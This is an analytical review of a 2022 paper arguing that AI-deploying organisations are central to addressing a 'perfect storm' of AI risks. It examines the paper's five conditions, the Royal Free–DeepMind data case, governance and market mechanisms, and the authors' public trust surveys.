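# Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey on AI-deploying organisations and the "perfect storm" of AI risks

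## The paper and its five conditions for harm

Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey (2022), in *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks*, argue that five conditions have come together to raise the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will harm society. AI systems are powerful and hard to see, the public knows little about them, organisations are deploying them fast, regulation lags behind, and many organisations that profess ethical principles for AI do not put them into practice. The three authors want the usual remedies of better law and better public education, but expect these to fall short unless the organisations that build and use AI take a central part.

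Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey use "AI-deploying organisation" to mean any organisation that develops AI, uses it, or does both. The term covers a technology company, a hospital that buys the company's software, and a government department. The harms they consider include lost privacy, biased decisions, mass surveillance, fake online content and the failure of critical systems. They do not discuss loss of control, the possibility that advanced AI systems might pursue their own ends and resist correction, and they assume throughout that an organisation could fix its system if it chose to.

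All three authors worked at the University of Queensland's business school, and Gillespie also had a post at Oxford's Centre for Corporate Reputation. Curtis works on responsible AI and applied ethics and has long been interested in genetic privacy, according to the University of Queensland's *Caitlin Curtis* page. Part of the research funding came through the university's KPMG Chair of Organisational Trust, awarded to Gillespie. KPMG is an accounting and consulting firm. Curtis and colleagues declare no conflict of interest.

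Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey submitted the paper on 7 December 2021. The journal *AI and Ethics* accepted it in April 2022, put it online that May and printed it in the first issue of its 2023 volume. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the paper went online, so the "AI" in the paper is mostly software that sorts, ranks and recognises, such as spam filters, shopping recommendations, credit scores and facial recognition. Chatbots appear as one familiar tool among several.

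### A metaphor from the financial crisis

Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey define a perfect storm as "a rare combination of events that creates an unusually bad situation". They take the phrase from the IMF's *The Perfect Storm* (2009), which summarises a lecture on the 2008 financial crisis by the fund's chief economist, Olivier Blanchard. Blanchard named four preconditions for the crisis: investors underestimated the risk of new assets, those assets were hard to value, financial institutions had become interconnected, and they had borrowed heavily against little capital.

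Blanchard also explained how these conditions turned a modest loss into a huge one. A bank that can no longer borrow has to sell assets. The forced sale lowers the price of similar assets, which reduces the capital of every other bank that holds them, so those banks sell too. A second spiral starts when a bank sells assets to restore its ratio of capital to assets. Each condition makes the spirals worse, because assets that are hard to value attract fewer buyers and sell for less, entanglement exposes more banks, and thin capital brings each bank closer to insolvency.

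Like Blanchard, Curtis and colleagues list conditions, but they don't give a step-by-step account of how the conditions amplify one another. They write that their five conditions work "synergistically", and their diagram links all five to a single outcome, harm to stakeholders and loss of trust. The word "rare" is also an odd fit, because slow-moving law and poor public understanding accompany most new technologies and don't pass quickly.

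### The five conditions

Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey list AI's power and invisibility first, though they rank none of the five conditions above the others. AI is invisible partly because the inner workings of many systems are opaque, so users, and sometimes the organisation that runs the system, cannot tell when an output is wrong. People also often don't notice that AI is being used. Someone refused credit by a bank, for example, may not know that software scored the application. These two problems need different remedies, because telling applicants about the software does not explain their score.

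Opacity does the most damage when a system is biased, because nobody catches the bias. Curtis and colleagues cite ProPublica's reporting on risk scores in criminal sentencing, and the finding of Larrazabal and colleagues that gender imbalance in medical-image datasets produces biased diagnostic software. They add that the people most affected are often the least powerful and the least aware that software is involved. As for power, they cite a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, which counted at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance, including 51% of advanced democracies. That count is now seven years old and measured use rather than abuse, although Curtis and colleagues also cite press reports of facial recognition aimed at ethnic minorities.

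The next condition is low public awareness and AI literacy. Following Long and Magerko, the paper defines AI literacy as the ability to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. People without these abilities cannot give meaningful consent to the use of their data, notice when an algorithm is nudging them, or contribute much to policy debates. Nearly all the evidence for this condition comes from Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey's own survey of 6,054 people in five Western countries. The reasoning also has a gap, because even a highly literate person cannot evaluate a system without knowing it is there. Literacy programmes therefore do little about hidden systems unless someone also discloses them.

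Rapid deployment increases the number of people an existing flaw can affect, but adds no new type of harm. The paper reports that global investment in AI rose 40% from 2019 to 2020, and that the share of companies deploying or piloting their own AI projects rose from 44% in 2018 to 57% in 2020. For a more recent measure, Zurich's *Embracing AI in a perfect storm* (2026), an insurer's article that uses the same metaphor, quotes a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations use AI, up from 55% in 2023. The surveys asked different things, so the apparent dip from 57% to 55% does not mean that adoption fell. The paper was right about the direction of the trend, though Zurich describes most organisations as still in the early stages of using AI.

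Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey point out that many public bodies buy AI tools from the same commercial suppliers, so a single product can spread its faults through several arms of the state. Citizens who dislike how an essential service uses AI often cannot go elsewhere, as they could with a shop.

On regulation, Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey grant that data protection and anti-discrimination law already covered parts of the problem in some countries. But they object that the law lagged behind the technology, that systems and data cross borders while statutes mostly don't, and that governments had so far produced mainly guidance. Apart from their own survey, the evidence is thin. They cite a poll of 1,578 technology employees, a large majority of whom wanted government to regulate AI, but employees' opinions are weak evidence of how well the law worked. This condition has also aged the most,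 since the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal when they wrote.

The last condition is the gap between principles and practice. The principles in question are seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group set out for the European Commission in 2019:

- human oversight, so that people stay in charge of the system
- safety and technical reliability
- protection of privacy and sound management of data
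- transparency about the system and its decisions
- fair treatment of diverse groups, without discrimination
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability for what the system does

Few people would disagree with any of these, which is part of the problem, because an organisation can endorse all seven without changing what it does. Acting on them means paying for tests, keeping staff who can overrule the software, and answering for its mistakes. Curtis and colleagues add that a published code can make matters worse, because it suggests that someone is managing the risk when often nobody is. They cite the Commission's own guidelines and an earlier report that Gillespie and Curtis wrote with KPMG as evidence that this gap between endorsement and action is common, and they use a London hospital trust as an example.

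### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust runs three hospitals in Britain's public health service. Curtis and colleagues write that it shared patient data with DeepMind, an AI company, to develop machine-learning tools, and that the stored data later moved to the United States when Google acquired DeepMind. Something did go badly wrong at the Royal Free, but several details in their account are mistaken.

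The trust signed an agreement with Google on 29 September 2015 and handed over identifiable records on about 1.6 million people that autumn. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app to warn clinicians of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, showed that the trust had shared far more data than this purpose required. The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer over more than five years, including those of patients who had never had the blood test on which the app relied. The contract also allowed Google to build tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems". According to the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), none of the patients knew about the transfer at the time, and nobody sought their consent. The public learned the scale of the transfer only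 in April 2016, from an investigation by *New Scientist*. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The ICO added in its *Royal Free* (2017) statement that patients "would not have reasonably expected" such use of their records.

As evidence that the data moved to the United States, Curtis and colleagues cite a Verge article by Vincent, *Privacy advocates sound the alarm after Google grabs DeepMind UK health app* (2018). Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, a year before the data deal, as Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018) notes. The alarm in November 2018 was over DeepMind's decision to pass its Streams team to Google Health. Vincent reported a change of corporate control and quoted the head of the Streams team, Dominic King, as saying that the data were still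 stored in the same place. The trust told Digital Health that this was a data centre in the UK.

The error most likely comes from Murdoch's *Privacy and artificial intelligence* (2021), a source for the same passage of the paper. Murdoch wrote that Google's takeover of the app had effectively transferred *control* over the stored data to the United States. That is a defensible reading of a corporate reorganisation, but a much weaker claim than that the data physically moved. Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reports that the trust later signed new agreements with Google Health UK and planned a migration to Google's cloud. But the trust remained the data controller, the body that decides how the data may be used.

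Streams was also a strange choice of AI system, because it contained no AI. According to Royal Free London, the law firm Linklaters audited Streams for the trust and found that it used only a simple decision tree, one used across the health service. DeepMind obtained ethics approval in November 2015 for a project to predict kidney injury with machine learning, but never pursued the wider programme that the project was part of.

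That leaves a case about data governance, parts of which support the paper's argument. Patients could not object to something they had never heard of. Redress was also hard to get. The Court of Appeal refused to let one claimant sue on behalf of all 1.6 million, because each of them would have needed a realistic prospect of winning, though the judges accepted that individual patients might have had good claims. But the case is poor evidence of a gap between voluntary principles and practice, because the European principles did not exist until 2019. The trust broke a statute, and the regulator made it change course.

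Murdoch gives a better reason for worry, which Curtis and colleagues mention only briefly. Hospitals often reassure patients that they remove names from data before sharing it. In one study Murdoch cites, an algorithm re-identified 85.6% of the adults in a dataset from which researchers had removed protected health information.

### How the conditions could reinforce one another

Curtis and colleagues state a few links between the conditions in passing. They say that hidden systems are harder to regulate, that organisations keep the public ignorant when they neglect transparency, and that the use of software goes unchallenged when it works behind the scenes and people understand little about it. The fuller chain below is a reconstruction that adds links they leave implicit.

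An organisation installs an AI system that the people it affects cannot see. They know little about AI and do not suspect that it is being used, so hardly anyone complains. The organisation therefore concludes that the system works, and legislators focus on other issues. With no legal pressure and no angry customers, the organisation does not act on its published principles and spends little on testing. Other organisations see a cheap system that seems to cause no trouble and buy it too. None of them discloses much, so the public stays uninformed.

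That is a feedback loop of the kind Blanchard had and the paper lacks. It is plausible, but the paper gives no data on its crucial step, from public silence to weak oversight inside organisations. The closest it comes is a mention of "runaway feedback loops" in predictive policing, where police patrol areas in which software predicts crime, record more crime because they are present, and feed those records back into the software. That loop works through data, though, and doesn't require an ignorant public or a weak regulator.

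Some of the interaction needs no loop at all, only multiplication. Take an invented example, which is not in the paper. Employers use a CV-screening system on 200,000 applicants, and it wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 4,000 people. One in ten of those people knows that software was involved, and one in ten of those who know can appeal successfully. That corrects 40 errors and leaves 3,960. In symbols, the errors that stand are

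*N* × *e* × (1 − *k* × *a*)

where *N* is the number of applicants, *e* the rate of wrongful rejection, *k* the share of wrongly rejected people who know about the software, and *a* the share of those who win an appeal. Deployment drives *N*. The gap between principles and practice shows up in *e*, invisibility and low awareness in *k*, and weak regulation in *a*. The table changes these singly and in combination. "Notice" means that every applicant learns about the software, and "right of review" means that half of those who know get their rejection overturned.

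| Case | Wrongful rejections | People who know | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | 3,960 |
| Ten times the applicants | 40,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 39,600 |
| Notice only | 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Right of review only | 4,000 | 400 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Notice and right of review | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Notice, right of review, ten times the applicants | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
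| Error rate halved, nothing else | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 1,980 |

Notice alone corrects 360 more errors than the starting point, and a right of review alone corrects 160 more. Together they correct 1,960 more, almost four times the sum of the two. This is about the most that "synergistically" can mean without a loop. Each measure does little alone because people need both to know they have reason to seek a review and to have somewhere to seek it.

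At ten times the scale, 20,000 errors remain uncorrected even with both protections in place, five times as many as at the start with almost no protection. This estimate is still optimistic, because it assumes that employers hire enough reviewers to handle 20,000 successful appeals, plus all the appeals from people whom the software correctly rejected.

The last row shows almost the same result as notice and review combined, without any applicant having to know or do anything. But somebody has to find out why the software makes mistakes and fix it, and the only people in a position to do that are those who work for the employers or for the company that sold them the system.

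## Why the authors put organisations at the centre

Curtis and colleagues never set out their case for organisations as a formal argument, but its steps are easy to recover:

1. Technology changes faster than law, so the law will rarely be up to date.
2. Even an up-to-date rule copes badly with edge cases, the rare situations at the limits of what a system has to handle.
3. AI systems and data cross borders, where most laws lose their force.
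4. With few exceptions, AI systems come from organisations, whether technology companies, other businesses or governments.
5. Organisations should therefore make their systems trustworthy before the law compels them to, and give outsiders evidence that they have done so.

The premises show that organisations can act sooner than legislators, but not that they will. A company that profits from a cheap, poorly tested system has an obvious reason to wait. The point about borders is also weaker than it looks, because a government can set conditions for selling in its market, wherever the seller is based.

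Curtis and colleagues cite Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) to support their claim that law is slow. But Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained mainly that binding law was missing, and argued that ethical principles would achieve little without it. That is a reason to legislate, but it doesn't show that legislators can't keep up.

### Policy levers

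Curtis and colleagues think that reducing the risks quickly will take policy levers, meaning rules or incentives that governments use to get organisations to adopt trustworthy practices. Their "rare example" of such a lever is the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which has since become law. Under the proposal, an organisation with a high-risk system had to show that it had put the trustworthy AI principles into practice before the system could get the conformity mark it needed to enter the European market. They also quote guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency: "Hold yourself accountable—or be ready for the FTC to do it for you."

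Policy levers are law, or depend on it, which is in some tension with the argument's opening claim that law is too slow. The best answer is probably that some laws go out of date faster than others. A ban on a particular technique may be outdated within two years, but a rule that makes every organisation test its systems, keep records and name someone responsible can last much longer, because each organisation works out what testing means for its own system. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, make the related point that companies do the work regulation in general requires, because only they can identify and manage the risks of their own systems. On this reading, organisations are central even under strict law, a position that is easier to defend than a call for voluntary restraint.

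### The recommendations

Most of the recommendations are for organisations. They should:

- develop ways to detect errors early
- let people contest decisions, and answer for the results
- submit to regular ethical reviews by an independent body
- adopt a code of conduct for AI
- join certification schemes and follow national standards for transparency and explanation
- assess the impact of their algorithms, with tools such as the Canadian government's
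- accept independent audits
- involve the whole organisation, since technical teams cannot do all this alone

The authors recommend that governments create policy levers, write regulation that fits AI, and cooperate across continents, ideally towards a common global approach. For educators, they recommend material on the AI that people use without noticing, starting with social media. They don't specify who should produce or pay for it.

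Several of the items for organisations come from the authors' survey, in which people said such assurance mechanisms would make them more willing to use AI. Willingness to use a system is not evidence that it is safe, so these items need other evidence to support them.

### The 2020 model

The paper gives almost no detail on how to do any of this. Gillespie and Curtis give much more in *Achieving Trustworthy AI* (2020), a report they wrote with three KPMG employees and which the paper cites. They argue that people trust an AI system when it works reliably (ability), respects ethical principles and the law (integrity), and benefits people or at least does them no harm (humanity). To achieve this, an organisation has to attend to six dimensions, which contain 22 practices in total.

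| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a practice |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational alignment | Strategy, processes, staff, accountability | Document who makes the key decisions about a system |
| Data | Quality and origin of data | Keep a copy of incoming data in its original form |
| Algorithms | Transparency, performance, robustness, reproducibility | Store logs and old versions so that staff can reproduce a past result |
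| Security | Access to data, attacks, re-identification | Assess whether someone could identify people in anonymised data |
| Legal | AI regulation, privacy, business conduct | Assess the effect on privacy early in the design |
| Ethics | Harm, fairness, shared benefits, explainability, contestability, human oversight | Monitor outcomes for unfair bias |

Contestability belongs to the ethics dimension. Gillespie and colleagues define it as the ability of anyone affected by an outcome to challenge it through a fair and accessible human review, with a remedy where appropriate. For example, CV-screening software might wrongly reject an applicant. Once the employer has told her about the software and given her somewhere to complain, whoever handles her complaint has to find out what happened.

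Human review depends on the other dimensions. If the employer has kept the applicant's original CV and a record of every change to it, the reviewer can see what the software read. With the logs and the old version of the model, the reviewer can run the application again. The reviewer also needs enough knowledge of AI to judge the result, and a documented chain of responsibility to find the manager who can reverse the decision. If the fault affected other applicants, regular monitoring should lead the employer to them. So a promise of human review is worth little unless somebody prepared for it when they built or bought the system.

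The practices can also conflict. For traceability, the employer should keep data in its original form, but for security it should not keep sensitive data longer than necessary. If it deletes the CV too early, nobody can reconstruct the decision. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off between transparency and security, because knowing how a system works helps attackers plan. Their model describes what a willing organisation would do, with no deadline for a review and no penalty for an employer that ignores the reviewer's findings.

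### Principles without enforcement

Mittelstadt gives reasons to doubt that organisations will be willing. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and must put the patient's interests first, while a company's developers answer to its shareholders. Medicine has centuries-old professional norms and tested ways of applying principles in daily practice, such as ethics committees. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can revoke the doctor's licence.

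He also cited evidence on codes of conduct, which Curtis and colleagues recommend. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes helped only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

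Curtis and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since the gap between principles and practice is one of their five conditions. Mittelstadt's proposals also overlap with theirs. He wanted to shift the focus from the ethics of individual professionals to the ethics of organisations, make accountability binding, and license developers of high-risk systems. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, offer a more practical answer, in which internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before launch. This turns a vague principle into a test that a system can fail, though the auditors still work for the company.

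It is harder to give organisations a motive to act voluntarily. Mittelstadt observed that companies act ethically to protect their reputations only while the public is paying attention. If Curtis and colleagues are right about the five conditions, the public mostly isn't, because people neither see AI systems nor know much about them. The conditions that make voluntary action necessary would therefore also weaken the motive for it.

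Gillespie and colleagues mention an exception, a large technology company that abandoned a recruitment system after it learned to favour men for technical roles. But a company with fewer scruples could have kept using the system, and the women it rejected would probably never have known about the bias.

### The ESG precedent

Curtis and colleagues point to environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting as a precedent for compelling organisations to act. In ESG reporting, companies account for matters such as their emissions and labour conditions. There is some evidence that this can work. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues of a British rule that made listed companies disclose their emissions in their annual reports. Those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

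That is evidence for mandatory reporting, but AI reporting is mostly voluntary. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents that they collected in early 2026 from 200 of the world's largest companies. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

Regulators can also add up emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide and compare one year with the next, but there is no agreed unit for unfairness or lost privacy. A company that has to report on AI ethics can therefore fill many pages without changing anything. Existing ESG reports are not very reassuring. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026), which deals with environmental effects, describes the quality and completeness of ESG information as uncertain. *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* (2024), a study of company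 practice, found that only a small percentage of companies publish their responsible AI policies.

Another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, makes large companies identify, prevent and mitigate environmental damage in their supply chains as well as report it. A similar duty for AI would suit Curtis and colleagues' aims better than a reporting rule, because they want organisations to manage AI risks, not only report them.

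### Who can fix a fault

Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer. If the model is less accurate on darker skin, patients may come to harm. The hospital controls how its doctors use the model but did not train it. It can compare the model's diagnoses with biopsies, restrict the model to patients on whom it works well, or stop using it, but retraining is usually up to the developer. Curtis and colleagues count both the hospital and the developer as AI-deploying organisations and give them the same recommendations.

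The shared label has the advantage that neither the hospital nor the developer can dismiss the fault as the other's business. Gillespie and colleagues also give buyers some attention, noting that buying AI responsibly takes different procedures from buying ordinary software. But if both organisations have a duty to detect errors early and nobody divides the work between them, the hospital may assume that the developer has tested for errors related to skin colour, while the developer assumes that the hospital will.

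Experts do distinguish between these roles. Saeri and colleagues compare the company documents with a survey in which 272 AI experts judged 24 risks over three rounds. The experts put the most responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey included some catastrophic risks that Curtis and colleagues leave out, so the ranking may not hold for a biased hiring tool. Companies in the roles that experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than other companies to acknowledge it.

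### Governing whole organisations

*Position*, by Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI developer Google DeepMind, discusses "entity governance", which means governing the organisation as a whole instead of one model at a time. Entity governance includes channels for reporting problems, safety committees and, in stricter forms, registration or licences. One reason for it is that a model can gain abilities after its developer has tested it, for example when someone connects it to new tools or gives it more computing power. An organisation with standing procedures can review such changes as they happen. This is a better reason to focus on organisations than any Curtis and colleagues gave, because it holds even if the law adapts quickly.

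Goemans and colleagues still regard entity governance as a foundation that needs other measures. Entity governance works badly for open-weight models because anyone can download and alter them. An organisation made the model, as Curtis and colleagues say, but that organisation no longer controls what happens to it. Licences can also protect established companies from new competitors, and internal procedures can turn into box-ticking.

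### Pressure from markets

Insurers, auditors, large customers and investors could apply some of the pressure that the law does not. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes how owners of commercial buildings made improvements, such as new roofs, after insurers raised premiums. A buyer as big as the US military can impose standards by refusing to buy from suppliers that don't meet them.

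Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets are enough, and they acknowledge several difficulties. Insurers struggle to price cover for a system whose workings they cannot inspect. Many companies build on the same few models, so a single fault could bring claims from all of them at once. Strict purchasing standards shut out suppliers who can't afford to comply. The pressure also came late in two of their success stories. Zoom hired outside security auditors after criticism of its flaws, and BP's investors pushed for reform after the 2010 oil spill.

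A formula that Tomei and colleagues use to value AI investments helps to explain why companies underinvest in safety:

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

Here *RAV* is what a project is worth to the company after allowing for risk, *E*(*X*) is the return the company expects, *σ*(*X*) is how widely the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Harm to other people enters the formula only if somebody makes the company pay for it.

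The invented CV-screening system from earlier wrongly rejects 4,000 applicants, of whom 40 win an appeal. If a new law made the employer pay $200 for each wrongful rejection and every error came to light, the employer would pay $800,000, and halving the error rate would save $400,000. If only the 40 successful appeals came to light, the employer would pay $8,000, and halving the error rate would save $4,000, which would not pay for much testing. A fine that depends on complaints therefore gives employers little incentive to reduce errors where AI use is hard to see. Independent audits could work better because auditors can look for errors without waiting for complaints.

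### The KPMG connection

Curtis and colleagues disclose the money from Gillespie's KPMG chair and thank their KPMG co-authors on the 2020 model for sharing insights. KPMG sells the kind of services that Curtis and colleagues recommend. *Trusted AI governance* (2024), a brochure from the firm's Australian branch, lists assessments of a client's AI governance, checks of compliance with standards, and assurance over particular algorithms. It also recommends hiring an external independent expert.

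The firm therefore stands to gain if organisations follow the paper's advice on outside review. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and researchers without this connection have given it too. Mittelstadt, for example, whose funding came from the Alan Turing Institute and the British Academy, called for independent ethical auditing.

### Curtis's advice to the Australian Senate

Two years after the paper appeared, Curtis's *Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) proposed a "dual approach" of regulation and a public statement of people's rights. The rights would include freedom from undue surveillance and from manipulation by AI, control over one's own image, and workers' access to explanations of how AI systems make hiring and promotion decisions.

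Curtis still warned that regulation might not be enough, and cited the 2022 paper in support of stronger governance. But the 2022 paper relied on organisations to make up the shortfall, whereas the submission relies on rights and contains little about what organisations should do voluntarily. The change may partly reflect the audience of senators, who can pass laws but cannot run a company's tests. It also helps address a weakness in the original argument, because an applicant with a right to an explanation would at least learn that software had screened her.

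Curtis wrote the submission alone, so it doesn't show what Gillespie and Lockey think. All three are still interested in organisations, though. The University of Queensland lists a 2026 case study by them and three other researchers on how to demonstrate trustworthy use of AI in public services.

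## Does the authors' survey support their case?

Nearly everything Curtis and colleagues write about public opinion comes from their own 2020 survey, published with KPMG in 2021 as *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The survey is good evidence that the public knows little about AI, but much weaker evidence for putting organisations at the centre, partly because of findings that are in the full report but not in the paper.

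The survey covered 6,054 people, roughly 1,200 each in the United States, Canada, the UK, Germany and Australia. They came from research panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, and the team matched each national sample to the census on age, gender and location. Most of the questions came from earlier published studies. Translators put the questions into German and Canadian French, then back into English to catch changes of meaning.

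A sample can match the census on those three points and still be unusual in other ways. For example, people who join survey panels are probably more comfortable with technology than average. If so, the public knew even less about AI than the respondents did, which would help the authors' case.

The survey's timing also makes it harder to compare Australia with the other countries. The Australian part began as a separate study, so Australians answered in June and July 2020 and everyone else in November and December. *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a University of Queensland press release about the survey, describes Australians as "leading the pack" in distrust. That may be true, but the difference could also reflect the five months of pandemic between the two rounds, when governments were promoting contact-tracing apps. The paper mostly uses averages across the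 five countries, which the timing affects less.

### The figures in the paper

Curtis and colleagues draw on the survey at almost every stage of their argument.

| Finding | Share of respondents | What it supports in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Expect mass surveillance, fake online content, cyber-attacks and data breaches to affect many people within a decade | 59–61% | AI is risky |
| Expect misdiagnosis, bias, job losses and failures of critical systems to affect their communities | 43–50% | AI is risky |
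| Had seen, read or heard anything about AI | 62% | Awareness is low |
| Use social media | 75% | Awareness is low |
| Know that social media uses AI | 41% | Awareness is low |
| Disagree, or are unsure, that current safeguards make AI safe | 63% | Regulation is insufficient |
| Expect some form of external regulation | 81% | Regulation is needed |
| Want to learn more about AI | 82% | Education is needed |
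| Consider each of the seven principles important for trust | about 95% | Organisations should act on the principles |
| Would be more willing to use AI if there were assurance mechanisms | 57–66% | Organisations should adopt them |

The social media figures are the most convincing, because they come from a test of knowledge with a right answer. If both percentages are shares of the whole sample, at least 34% of respondents, close to half of all social media users, used social media without knowing that it relied on AI. People were better at recognising AI in virtual assistants and chatbots, which they talk to, than in email filters, which run in the background. This fits the paper's claim that AI is often invisible.

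The figures on risk are forecasts by people who mostly rated their own understanding of AI as low. They show that the public was worried, which matters to politicians and to companies that want customers, but not how likely any of these harms was or how many people had already suffered one. And if people rarely notice when software treats them unfairly, as the paper argues, a survey will miss many of the cases the authors care about most.

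The figure for regulation is 67% in the full report and 63% in the paper, a difference too small to affect the argument. It matters more that both figures combine people who thought the safeguards inadequate with people who had no firm view. In the sample, 38% had never seen, read or heard anything about AI, and many of these people can hardly have had a considered opinion of the rules that govern it.

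The same habit produced the survey's best-known number, the University of Queensland's announcement that 72% of people "don't trust" AI. The full report divides them into 37% who were unwilling to trust it and 35% who were neutral. Only 28% were willing, fewer than were unwilling, so trust was low either way. But a neutral person might be won over by one good experience, or might not have thought about it.

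The 95% who endorse the principles include people who called them only moderately important. The question was also very easy to agree with, because respondents didn't have to say whether they would pay more for a private service or wait longer for a decision so that a human could check it. An organisation learns from this that people like privacy and fairness, but not which to put first when they conflict.

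### What predicts trust in AI

The full report contains a statistical model that the paper never mentions. The three researchers used it to estimate how strongly various beliefs predict a person's trust in AI, and they expressed each estimate as a path coefficient.

To calculate path coefficients, researchers first convert every variable to the same unit, the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. They then estimate the effect of each belief while holding the other beliefs constant. The result has the form

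*T* = .55 × *S* + .20 × *X* + … + *e*

where *T* is trust in AI, *S* is the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient, *X* is the next strongest predictor, and *e* is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The dots stand for weaker predictors.

Suppose that people rate their trust from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points (an invented figure). If two people differ by one standard deviation in their confidence in the safeguards and match on every other predictor, the model predicts that the more confident one will score 0.66 points higher on trust. The same difference in the next strongest predictor would correspond to only 0.24 points. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the squared coefficients would give the share of the variation in trust that each accounts for, about 30% for confidence in the safeguards and 4% for the next strongest predictor.

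Better laws may make people trust AI more, but the researchers' model cannot establish this, because each person answered all the questions on a single occasion. Someone who already likes AI may assume that the government has it under control. And some people trust institutions in general, so they trust both the law and the technology. If this general outlook correlated at .74 with belief in the safeguards and at .74 with trust in AI, that belief and that trust would correlate with each other at .74 × .74, or about .55, even if neither influenced the other. The model is more elaborate than this example, but it can only adjust for things the researchers measured.

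### Law first, or outside checks?

If belief in the safeguards does drive trust, the obvious reading is that the public wants law first. Other answers support this reading. Only 22% of respondents had high confidence in commercial organisations to regulate AI, and only 24% in technology companies, while 81% expected external regulation. These numbers are awkward for Curtis and colleagues, who ask organisations to act before the law makes them. The paper should have reported the low confidence in companies alongside the support for assurance mechanisms.

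Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey can reply that the question about confidence concerned who should regulate AI, and that their paper never proposes that companies replace regulators. A person can doubt that a bank should write the rules for AI and still want the bank to test its credit-scoring software. On this second reading, people want somebody other than the company to check the company's work, and care less about whether the check comes from a law or a certification scheme.

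The answers on assurance mechanisms ought to help decide between these readings. Independent ethical review made 66% of respondents more willing to use AI, which fits the idea that people want outside checks. But an organisation's own code of conduct did almost as well, at 64%. People with little confidence in companies should be much less reassured by a code that a company writes for itself.

Perhaps respondents assumed that somebody would enforce the code. More likely, most people will favour any safeguard when a survey mentions no drawbacks. If so, the 57–66% range is little help in deciding which mechanism an organisation should choose. Mittelstadt's evidence that codes rarely change behaviour unless organisations enforce them is a better guide, and it counts against the option that 64% of the public found reassuring.

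An experiment could have separated the effects of the different assurances. Researchers could describe the same diagnostic software to randomly chosen groups of patients, telling one group that an independent body reviews it, another that the hospital has a code of conduct, and a third that the law requires testing. They could then offer everyone a choice between the software and a longer wait for a doctor. The differences between the groups would show which assurance changes what people choose, and by how much.

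Without such an experiment, the second reading still fits more of the answers. It explains the demand for regulation, the lack of confidence in companies and the appeal of independent review, and has trouble only with the code of conduct. But it gives little support to the case for voluntary action. Companies that would fail an outside check are the least likely to volunteer for one, so someone has to be able to require it. The survey therefore supports the paper's policy levers better than it supports the appeal for organisations to act before they are legally required to.

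### The later surveys

The same three researchers and two colleagues published a survey of 17 countries in 2023. They collected the answers in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gillespie and Lockey then led a much larger survey without Curtis. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48,340 people in 47 countries completed it online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with just over 1,000 in each country. KPMG again paid for part of the work and people from the firm advised on it, though the university team ran the research independently.

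Some respondents answered questions about AI in general, and others about one of three uses: generative AI such as ChatGPT, AI in healthcare, and AI in human resources. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI, 70% thought regulation was necessary, and 43% thought the current laws were adequate.

The rise from 28% willing to trust AI in 2020 to 46% in 2025 doesn't show a big improvement, because the two surveys covered different countries. The 2020 survey covered five rich Western countries, while the 2025 survey also covered 17 emerging economies, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced ones. Even the 39% is an average over a different set of countries from the original five.

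A fair comparison needs the same countries and the same questions. In the 17 countries with data for both 2022 and 2024, Gillespie and colleagues found that willingness to rely on AI fell in most of them, and that more people were worried. In Brazil, the share of people who felt worried rose from half to 75%, and the share who thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. So trust mostly fell where the data allow a proper comparison, although the headline numbers suggest that it rose.

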